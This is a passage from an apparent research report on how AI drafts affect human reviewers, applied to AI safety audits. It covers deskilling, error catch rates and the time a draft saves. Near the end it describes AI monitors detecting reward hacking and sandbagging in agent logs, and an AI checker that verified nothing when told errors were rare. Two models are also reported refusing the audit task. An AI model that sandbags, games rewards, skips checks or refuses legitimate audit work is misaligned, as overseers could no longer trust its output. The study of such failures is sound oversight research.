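Budzyń and colleagues tried to measure such a loss among doctors. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy. The system was switched off on some days, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI arrived, using how often a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

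Before AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 colonoscopies done without its help, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

The comparison has a serious weakness because other things changed besides the introduction of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them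 were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when most of the inspection happens.

The results with AI switched on make the lost-skill explanation less certain. In those examinations, doctors found adenomas 25.3 percent of the time, which is also below the earlier unaided rate of 28.4 percent. AI had raised detection in many randomised trials, so if only unaided skill had changed, the rate with AI would probably have been above 28.4 percent. Different patients, a heavier workload or doctors becoming less attentive in all their examinations could explain the shortfall, and after statistical adjustment it might be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so if the doctors did get worse, they seem to have missed mainly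 the less dangerous growths.

Even a real decline after three months need not mean that doctors had lost an ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a letter that doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors who use AI look for its marks instead of looking for growths. That would be a change of habit, which is probably easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

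In their reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill through AI. A study by Okumura and colleagues offers some evidence in the other direction, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes it as a reassuring signal. AI could plausibly also teach people, since a doctor may learn to recognise a kind of growth after AI marks one she had overlooked.

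An auditor could learn from good drafts in the same way, for instance by discovering a type of test he had not known about. But he would learn nothing about split-up requests from the draft in the example, because it leaves them out. After two years of such drafts, he might open a folder that has no draft and no longer think to ask which attacks the developer should have tried. This is speculation, and safety auditing is too young for anyone to have compared auditors before and after years of working from drafts.

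If the effect is real, it will also distort experiments that test whether AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues note that AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent in their second period. The benefit disappears when compared with the 28.4 percent that doctors achieved before AI was introduced. A trial that compares draft-based audits with unaided ones could be misleading in the same way if its unaided auditors have spent the previous two years editing drafts.

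## How many errors do reviewers catch in AI-written material?

The experiments closest to audit work tested online workers, doctors, teachers and office staff, not AI safety auditors. Reviewers caught about four fifths of the errors in some experiments and about a quarter in others.

### Checking figures against their source

Auditors often have to compare a figure in a draft with the document it came from. The largest experiment tested a simple version of this task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people online and showed each person ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to accept it or flag it as wrong. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, imitating mistakes that language models make on such tables, and knew the right answers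 from earlier work by experts.

The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error. Participants caught 82 percent of errors with wrong digits and about 77 percent of those where the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31 percent of errors where the figure broke a rule for what counted as valid, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company, although these rules were at the bottom of every screen. One table contained a correct figure that took specialist knowledge to recognise, and only 21 percent of participants judged it correctly. So when the task required understanding and not just comparison, most participants got it wrong, whether or not the figure was correct.

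A safety audit could easily contain errors of this harder type. A draft finding might quote a monitor's detection rate accurately but take it from a test of an older model. A reviewer who only checks the figure against its source will accept it. A professional auditor knows the subject far better than an online worker paid £1.95 for the task and would probably catch more of these errors, but the experiment can't show how many more.

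Beck and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to see either three correct figures or three wrong ones first. This made no difference to how well they checked the remaining seven. The result is only weak evidence against the idea that people relax when a source is usually right, because four of the remaining seven figures were wrong. Even participants who started with three correct figures were checking an AI that was wrong four times out of ten, so they had little reason to trust it, unlike an auditor whose AI tool has produced accurate drafts for months.

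Participants who had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error flagged fewer figures than the others, so they missed more real errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was 68 percent with the extra step and 66 percent without it, and a fuller statistical analysis found no reliable difference. In an audit, missing an error is worse than questioning a correct figure, because the error ends up in the published review, while the needless question might waste an hour. Auditors face a similar temptation to let errors pass, because approving a finding takes a moment, while objecting requires reasons and may start an argument with the developer.

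A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect either. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed unattainable. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, money combined with immediate feedback did help. The feedback may have been the main reason, but this is only a guess because the two studies' tasks were so different.

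Attitude to AI predicted performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a favourable view accepted more wrong figures. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. The pattern remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. However, participants already held these attitudes before the study, so the result doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work.

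Beck and colleagues note that AI researchers tend to have positive attitudes towards AI and might therefore overlook errors when they evaluate AI systems. It is unclear whether safety auditors' attitudes would make them more or less likely to overlook errors, because they may worry a great deal about advanced AI and still depend on AI tools all day, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. Six general questions could hardly distinguish between those two attitudes.

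The time people spent was a poor guide to how carefully they had checked, so an audit firm could not learn much about the quality of a review from hours alone. Participants spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), and total time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After adjustment for other factors, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

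The experiment's main weakness is that it had no group extracting the figures without an AI suggestion. Beck and colleagues say they would have liked to include one but couldn't. The 31 percent might therefore be because the suggestions misled people, or only because the rules were hard to apply.

### Doctors who missed an emergency

The participants in that experiment knew that their only task was to check, whereas in much professional work people check a draft because they want to send it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 practising primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors.

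Two of these were errors of commission: a misspelled medication name and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two drafts left out something essential. One did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the other treated a child's illness as a stomach bug, although the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

Each error in the AI-written drafts was missed by at least 65 percent of the 20 doctors. Five doctors flagged the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts that contained errors. Afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use.

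Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. The invented auditor did the same when she softened one adjective and signed. A record of edits therefore doesn't prove that anyone checked the content.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the doctors' catch rate was roughly a quarter to a third for both omissions and objective errors. This is surprising, since omissions should be harder to notice, but two errors of each kind are far too few to establish whether they are. These omissions were also easier to find than many in a safety audit, because a doctor needed only the patient's message and ordinary medical knowledge to see what the reply lacked.

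AI checkers seem to have a particular problem with omissions. Fox and colleagues had language models score medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Each flawed note was paired with a sound one, and a useful checker should have scored the flawed one lower. Eight versions of the checker did so 79 to 94 percent of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would have achieved 50 percent. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the best method still flagged only 37 percent of the notes with omissions. If a reviewer asks a second model whether a draft leaves anything out, a "no" is therefore weak evidence that the draft is complete.

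Radiologists did much better in an exercise where their job was to find errors. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked errors in radiology reports without knowing how many had been planted in each. They marked an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. In reports with no planted errors, they marked an average of 0.1. These counts include every mark, so some may not correspond to planted errors, but the radiologists evidently noticed many of the planted errors.

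Two things besides the difference in material could explain why the radiologists did better. They were looking for errors rather than working through a batch of messages, and most of the reports they read had errors, compared with 4 of the 18 patient messages. Biro and colleagues suspected that the many good drafts had made the doctors less vigilant. An audit body can give someone the sole job of finding errors, but it can't ensure that errors will be common in the material that person reviews.

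Medical Economics mentions no comparison group in Biro and colleagues' experiment. The experiment is good evidence that competent people can miss serious errors in AI drafts, but it involved 20 doctors and a simulated inbox, so it is weak evidence about how often they miss them at work.

### One wrong grade with two labels

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece treated AI material differently by changing only what they were told about its source. Each teacher saw a student's exercise and a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an AI grading system. A list on the screen showed which of the student's five answers were correct.

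The grade was always wrong. The student deserved an 8 in the harsh version, where four of the five answers were correct, and a 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The teachers then gave their own grades, and Goulas and colleagues measured how far these were from the right ones.

In the harsh version, believing that an AI rather than a colleague had given the 5 had a real but modest effect on teachers' errors. Their grades were off by an average of 1.38 points when they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 points when they thought an AI had, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14 percent. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and region raises the difference to 0.30 points, which gives the headline figure of a 22 percent larger error.

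In the lenient version, by contrast, the difference between the labels was not statistically significant. Teachers ended up 1.93 points from the right grade with the colleague's label and 1.81 with the AI's. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the harsh version.

Goulas and colleagues think that teachers take strictness in an AI as a sign of ability. As Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." Teachers rated a lenient AI around 2 points below an equally lenient colleague for ability, fairness, intentions and responsibility, on a scale from −5 to +5. In the researchers' view, teachers were suspicious enough of the lenient AI to correct its grade at least as well as they corrected a colleague's.

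The evidence is fairly weak for Goulas and colleagues' explanation, which attributes most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more competent. Teachers rated the grader only after they had decided on a grade, so those who left the harsh grade alone may have called the grader competent to justify their decision. The ratings also don't fit the explanation well, because teachers considered the colleague more able than the AI even in the harsh version, although the gap was smaller.

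Another possibility is that teachers disliked lowering a weak student's grade from 5 to 2. Several wrote that they consider illness, learning difficulties or a student's family situation when they grade. A general reluctance to be harsh would explain why teachers corrected the lenient grade less fully than the harsh one under both labels, and it might have limited the label's effect.

In a safety audit, lenient errors, which rate a safeguard as better than it is, are usually more dangerous than harsh ones. It is somewhat encouraging that the AI label did not make teachers measurably worse at correcting lenient errors. But they corrected those errors less fully than harsh ones, whoever had made them. Auditors might be similarly reluctant for other reasons, such as not wanting to upset people at the developer whom they work with every day.

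Evidence from breast screening suggests that people don't defer more to machines than to other people. Two readers assess each mammogram, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared what the second reader did after a first opinion from an AI or from a person. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if it came from the AI. They also dismissed a few of the AI's correct warnings. However, the AI and the human first readers made different mistakes, and the AI's may have been easier to spot because it raised more false alarms. Goulas and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the error identical.

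### Polished drafts

The experiments on why drafts influence people left open whether fluent prose itself makes readers less critical. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, came closer to testing this when it asked 903 office workers to evaluate a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two flaws. It described a new self-help site but no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site rather than by a fall in requests.

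One group read a rough version and another read a version that an AI had polished. A third group got the polished version with the words "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

Readers of the polished version were 22 percent less likely to notice the missing plan and 15 percent less likely to notice the poor measure of success. They were also 18 percent less willing to offer criticism. Atlassian doesn't report what share of readers caught each problem, so the 22 percent drop could be from 90 to 70 percent or from 10 to about 8 percent.

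People spent 62 percent more time on the polished version but found fewer flaws in it. Atlassian also says they read it 31 percent more slowly. Slower reading alone would not account for all the extra time, so the polished version must have been longer, probably by between a tenth and a quarter. The extra words, rather than any reassurance from smooth prose, may have made the flaws harder to see. The extra time also doesn't fit well with the idea that people save effort on work that looks finished, at least if time is a measure of effort.

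According to Atlassian, labelling the proposal an "early draft" almost entirely removed the effect of its polish. Readers were as willing to criticise it as the rough version, and the share who considered it close to final fell from 37 to 21 percent. But these figures measure how readers saw the proposal, and Atlassian doesn't report how many flaws they found with the label. The same group also received a request for feedback, so the results don't show how much of the change came from the label alone.

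A language model scored the written answers, so it is somewhat unclear what counted as noticing a flaw. A software company may also prefer a finding that lets customers keep using AI as long as they add a label. Still, the missing plan is one of the few omissions in these experiments that reviewers could detect only by asking what a good document should contain. Safety auditors have to ask this all the time, for example when a risk report describes a monitor but not who responds to its alerts.

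### Did expertise protect reviewers?

Experts resisted wrong AI output better than beginners did, but many were still misled. The clearest evidence comes from radiology studies that compared readers with different amounts of experience.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3 percent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8 and 45.5 percent.

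The fall in performance probably exaggerates the harm from incorrect suggestions, because correct suggestions help radiologists who would otherwise have made a mistake. The same radiologists may therefore perform better with correct suggestions than they would unaided.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

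Experience seems to have protected readers completely here, but with only 30 readings in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A mark may also be easier to dismiss than a classification. A reader can look at a marked blood vessel and see that it is normal, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment got a classification of the whole mammogram. An AI-drafted audit finding usually contains both kinds of output, with specific claims that an auditor can look up and an overall rating that the auditor can't.

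AI can also mislead doctors who have been trained to use it. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians completed a 20-hour AI literacy course and then worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, but for one group the researchers had inserted serious errors into its suggestions. That group reasoned significantly worse than the group that got error-free suggestions. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

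In Goulas and colleagues' experiment with teachers, the label effect in the harsh version appeared mainly in those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Years of teaching made no clear difference. Some of these comparisons are uncertain because the groups' ranges overlap. Goulas and colleagues suggest that the humanities teachers deferred more because grading in their subjects involves more personal judgement. If so, auditors may be more easily swayed on whether a safeguard is "adequate" than on what percentage of attacks it stopped.

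In Atlassian's test, the polish hardly affected managers or people aged 46 and over, while people under 30 and entry-level employees noticed far fewer flaws. Older participants in *Bias in the Loop* also missed fewer errors than those under 35. Age appears to help in all three experiments, but it isn't a proxy for the same thing in each. An older manager has probably read many bad proposals, whereas an older online worker has no obvious professional advantage in reading emissions tables and might just be more patient.

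It would be risky to assume that safety auditors are like the very experienced radiologists. Many auditors know a lot about machine learning, but the field is so new that hardly anyone has spent decades judging safety claims and learning which ones were wrong. Familiarity with AI is no substitute for that experience, since the teachers who were confident with technology and the online workers who thought well of AI were among those who let more of its errors through.

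### Why a low catch rate doesn't prove that AI is to blame

Fifteen of the 20 doctors in Biro and colleagues' study did not flag the child's ketoacidosis. To find out whether the AI draft misled them, researchers would have to show the same message to similar doctors without a draft. If 90 percent of those doctors recognised the emergency, the draft would have done great harm. If only 25 percent did, the same share as with the draft, it would have made no difference, and the problem would be that the symptoms are hard to recognise in a written message.

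People also miss errors that they believe another person made. In Goulas and colleagues' study, teachers reviewed a grade that was 3 points too harsh, with the correct answers in front of them. Those who thought a colleague had given the grade still ended up 1.38 points from the right one. Those who thought AI had given it did only slightly worse, so looking at the AI group alone would wrongly suggest that AI caused most of the failure.

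Human drafts also contain errors. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found sentences with errors in 11.0 percent of reports written by other radiologists and 12.3 percent of those from an AI system, a difference well within the margin of error. Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and the models flagged at least one material discrepancy in every note. No person confirmed those discrepancies, so the true share may be lower. An audit team that replaced its AI drafts with a junior colleague's would still have to check them.

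Most of these experiments had some comparison, but usually not one that shows whether a draft makes reviewers worse than they would be unaided. Changing the label shows how people react when they believe a machine produced something, and comparing wrong suggestions with correct ones shows how much it matters whether the AI is right.

The fair way to compare doctors who review AI drafts with doctors who write their own replies is to count the errors that remain in the message the patient receives. A doctor who writes her own reply has no draft in which to overlook a misspelled medication name, but she might misspell it herself. For an audit, the equivalent measure would be the number of errors in the published finding.

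Of the experiments on reviewers in the table below, only the one on brain scans compared reviewers' work with and without AI. It tested how they handled false marks on images, not errors in written drafts.

| Experiment | Reviewers and task | Main result | Compared with | Unaided comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers checking emissions figures | Caught 82%, about 77% or 31% of errors, depending on type | Other versions of the same AI-labelled task | No |
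| Biro and colleagues, as reported by Medical Economics | 20 doctors editing replies to patients | At least 65% missed each of four errors | No group reported | None reported |
| *RadMatch* | 4 radiologists marking errors in reports | Marked 1.3, 2.7 and 4.2 errors where 1–2, 3–4 and 5–7 were planted | Reports with no planted errors | No |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers revising a wrong grade | Harsh grade: 1.58 points off with the AI label, 1.38 with a colleague's; no clear difference for the lenient grade | Same grade with a human label | No |
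| *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* | Second readers of mammograms | About twice the odds of a correct decision after a wrong AI opinion as after a wrong human one | Human first opinions | No |
| Atlassian | 903 office workers reviewing a proposal | 22% and 15% less likely to notice two flaws after AI polish | Rough version of the proposal | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists classifying mammograms | 19.8% to 45.5% correct after a wrong suggestion, depending on experience | Correct suggestions | No |
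| Trial summarised by NEJM Clinician | 44 physicians working through six cases | Worse reasoning when the AI's advice contained errors | AI advice without errors | No |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | 9 readers assessing brain scans | False marks swayed inexperienced readers strongly and very experienced ones not measurably | Same scans without AI | Yes |

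## Can a review that starts from a draft be better than an unaided one?

An unaided reviewer also makes mistakes and usually has time to review only part of the evidence. A draft can therefore be worth using even if it leaves some errors in the published audit, as long as working without it would have left more.

The best argument for drafts is how much evidence they can cover. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) discusses a test in which eight language models extracted data from thousands of research papers. Together they needed less than an hour for work that would have taken a person an estimated 6,500 hours, or more than three years. Their accuracy ranged from high to low, depending on what they extracted. A careful person might have been more accurate on the harder items, but would have finished less than 3 percent of the work in a month.

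People also get worse at searching when there is little to find. In a blog post, Voss recounts a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe in which trained observers missed about 7 percent of targets when targets were common and 30 percent or more when they were rare, even if the observers had been told about the effect. An auditor who reads hundreds of routine logs to find one bad one faces a similar problem, but so does someone who checks good drafts, because errors in them are rare too.

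AI can also do groundwork that reviewers would otherwise have no time for. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes a security audit of the Miden VM, software for proving that a program ran correctly. Before the code review, his firm, Trail of Bits, spent six months using AI agents to build analysis tools. The tools found flaws, including one that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds. The work also produced 95 machine-checked proofs about the Miden core library. Reviewers don't have to trust a model's reasoning in such a proof, though a person should still confirm that it proves the right thing. However, few claims in a safety audit can be checked by machine in this way.

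Finally, people and models make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses of invented cases, mixed groups of people and AI models did better than either alone because some of their errors cancelled out. This is a good reason to use both, but a weaker reason to start from the AI's draft, because a reviewer who has read the draft may repeat its errors.

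### Counting the errors that remain

Suppose a share *e* of the draft's findings is wrong and the reviewer catches a share *c* of these. The share of wrong findings in the published audit is then *e*(1 − *c*), plus any errors the reviewer adds. The draft helps only if this total is below *u*, the share an unaided reviewer would get wrong.

In an invented audit with 200 findings, a draft with an error rate *e* of 5 percent contains 10 errors, and an unaided reviewer with an error rate *u* of 4 percent would make 8. If the reviewer catches 30 percent of the draft's errors, 7 remain, so the draft helps slightly. If she catches only 10 percent, 9 remain, and the audit would have been better without the draft. The two methods tie at 20 percent, as long as she adds no errors. If she catches 30 percent but also changes two correct findings into wrong ones, the total is 9.

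The audit's accuracy depends less on the reviewer when the draft is better. If 3 percent of the draft's findings were wrong, it would contain 6 errors, and a reviewer who signed it without reading it would publish a more accurate audit than a colleague working without a draft.

Catch rates measured in other fields ran from about a quarter to four fifths. At any rate in that range, the review that starts from a draft does better than the unaided one in this invented example, but only just at the lower end, where a catch rate of 25 percent leaves 7.5 errors. Nobody has measured *e* or *u* for safety audits, and a difference of a few points in either could easily change the answer.

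Omissions need a separate count, because a finding that the draft leaves out isn't one of the 200. Suppose the evidence contains 20 problems that belong in the audit. The draft mentions 16, and the reviewer finds one of the other four, so the published version is missing three. An unaided reviewer might miss two if she read all the evidence, or eleven if she had time for only half of it. The draft could therefore reduce false statements and increase omissions, or the reverse. A single missing test failure might also matter more than all the false statements together.

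### Experiments with an unaided group

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from outside safety auditing, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well people did with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, or roughly 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than whichever was better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

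In more than 95 percent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does with a draft. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One research group used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the corresponding figures were 55, 73 and 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. If so, drafts should help most on questions that auditors could already answer fairly well.

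That analysis is now mainly of historical interest. Most of the systems were older prediction tools, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. However, the loss reappeared in the team's October 2026 update. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and drew 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

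If an audit body will require a human signature anyway, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and it favours AI. But the average combines accuracy with speed and creative quality, so a faster audit with the same number of errors would count as an improvement. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation.

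The update is also an example of model-drafted material. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check. A second agent from another model family agreed closely with the first, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that different models can make similar mistakes.

Trials with doctors, where the work is closer to weighing a file of evidence, have had mixed results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one trial by Goh and colleagues, but it did raise their scores on patient-care decisions in another. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

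AI can also make people much less accurate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) revisits an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI answered correctly 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for those with GPT-4 and 60.0 percent for those who had also received an overview of prompting. Current models might do this task easily. The danger for an auditor is that a task the model does badly can look exactly like one it does well.

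### Which cases to leave to people

An audit body could use AI for some findings and not for others. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this kind of division with online fact-checkers. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and they could search the internet. In some conditions they also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 70 percent of the statements given a 70 percent probability were true.

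The first stage measured how accurate 1,501 people were at each level of AI confidence. They did worse than the AI when its estimate was below 33 or above 69 percent, and better when it was in between. When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The researchers then tested several divisions of labour on new participants.

| Who decided | Correct |
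|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its estimate | 74.9% |

People were more accurate when they saw the AI's estimate. But they did slightly worse than the AI alone, because they corrected some of its errors and added slightly more of their own. The best results came from letting the AI settle the cases where it was confident. On the remaining cases, seeing the estimate made almost no difference.

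The experiment also found that people gave the AI's estimates too little weight, yet made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. Both can happen together because effort determines how much people find out for themselves, and weight determines how they combine it with the estimate. Suppose the AI rates a statement 95 percent likely to be true. A participant sees little reason to search for long, so he skims one web page. He finds a sentence that seems to contradict the statement and answers "false", trusting his brief search more than the AI.

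Agarwal and colleagues attribute the low weight participants gave the AI's input mainly to overconfidence in their own information, and hardly at all to distrust of the AI. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29 percent were true. The loss of effort did only modest harm.

In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, people followed the chatbot's wrong answers most of the time. One possible reason is that the fact-checkers saw only a probability and could look for their own evidence, while the puzzle-solvers got a confident answer with an explanation, which is more like an audit draft.

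The fact-checkers were also not experts. About 65 percent of the statements were true, so someone who always answered "true" would have done almost as well as the people who worked without the estimates. Skilled auditors should contribute more. A safety audit also couldn't let a model settle every finding it rates at least 70 percent likely, because up to three in ten of the least certain ones would be wrong. A much stricter threshold might work for checking figures against their source, where someone can test whether the model's confidence is accurate, but probably not for judging an agent's motives.

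### How much time a draft saves

Whether drafts free auditors for harder questions depends on how long checking takes. Lijo argues that time saved means little without the number of extra errors that get through. Dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors gives the correction time per error at which the tool stops being worthwhile. In the consultants' experiment, the less accurate of the two AI groups finished 11.5 minutes sooner, but its share of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. The tool would therefore have been worthwhile only if a wrong answer could be corrected within about 47 minutes (11.5 divided by 0.245). Correcting a wrong safety finding after publication would usually take far longer.

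Lijo also gives a simple model of how long someone should keep checking. If a draft contains an error, the reviewer has the same chance of finding it in every minute of searching, and needs κ minutes on average. After *V* minutes, the chance that an existing error is still undetected is e^(−*V*/κ), where e is about 2.718. A missed error results in a loss of *C* minutes, and one that the reviewer finds takes *R* minutes to repair. Another minute of checking is worthwhile until the chance that an undetected error remains falls to κ/(*C* − *R*).

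The draft's original error rate does not appear in that expression, so in this model a better AI shortens the checking but leaves as many errors in the published work. The published work becomes more accurate only once the AI's error rate is already below the stopping point, where checking is no longer worth the time.

To apply the model to the invented audit, suppose that finding an error takes an hour on average, that an error in a published finding does as much harm as losing 1,000 hours of work, and that repairs take almost no time. The reviewer should then check each finding until the chance of a remaining error is 0.1 percent. If that chance starts at 5 percent, this takes 3.9 hours per finding, or about 780 hours for all 200. If it starts at 0.5 percent, she needs about 320 hours in total. When errors are this harmful, a draft saves much less time than it seems to.

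A reviewer who thinks the error rate is 0.5 percent when it is really 5 percent would also stop after about 320 hours. She would look faster but leave ten times as many errors as a colleague who knew the true rate. The model is crude, since it allows only one error per draft and assumes the reviewer never raises a false alarm.

Review time also limits how much time a fast AI can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every draft, the work can be at most 3.6 times as fast, even if no draft needs correcting. If the expert has to redo every draft that isn't rated better than human work, the work is only 1.12 times as fast.

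The paper's own experiment tested AI reviewers, not people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs of nine figures each and could look up the company filings. In 30 percent of the briefs, one figure was deliberately wrong. When the model was given this rate, no wrong figure got through. When its instructions put the rate at 3 percent, it looked up nothing for 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. An added instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In most of those trials, the model called the rate unverified but still checked nothing.

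This was a small experiment on one model, whose instructions stated the cost of checking and of errors, so it can't show how a human auditor would behave. It is more relevant to audit teams that ask a second model to check the first one's draft. They could avoid the problem by requiring the checker to look up every figure, however accurate the first model has been. They would need a lot of evidence to justify skipping the checks. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 checked drafts without an error.

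### Models that audit agent logs

Of everything auditors read, they most need help with AI agents' logs, as the METR and Redwood investigation showed. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well models find bad behaviour in such logs. They compared the models' verdicts with labels that people had already given to a METR collection of transcripts. The AI auditors included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Two other Claude models refused the task.

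At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and about 80 percent of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging examples were artificial. Researchers had typically told a model to sabotage a task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning, so the 80 percent might not hold for a model that sandbags without being told to.

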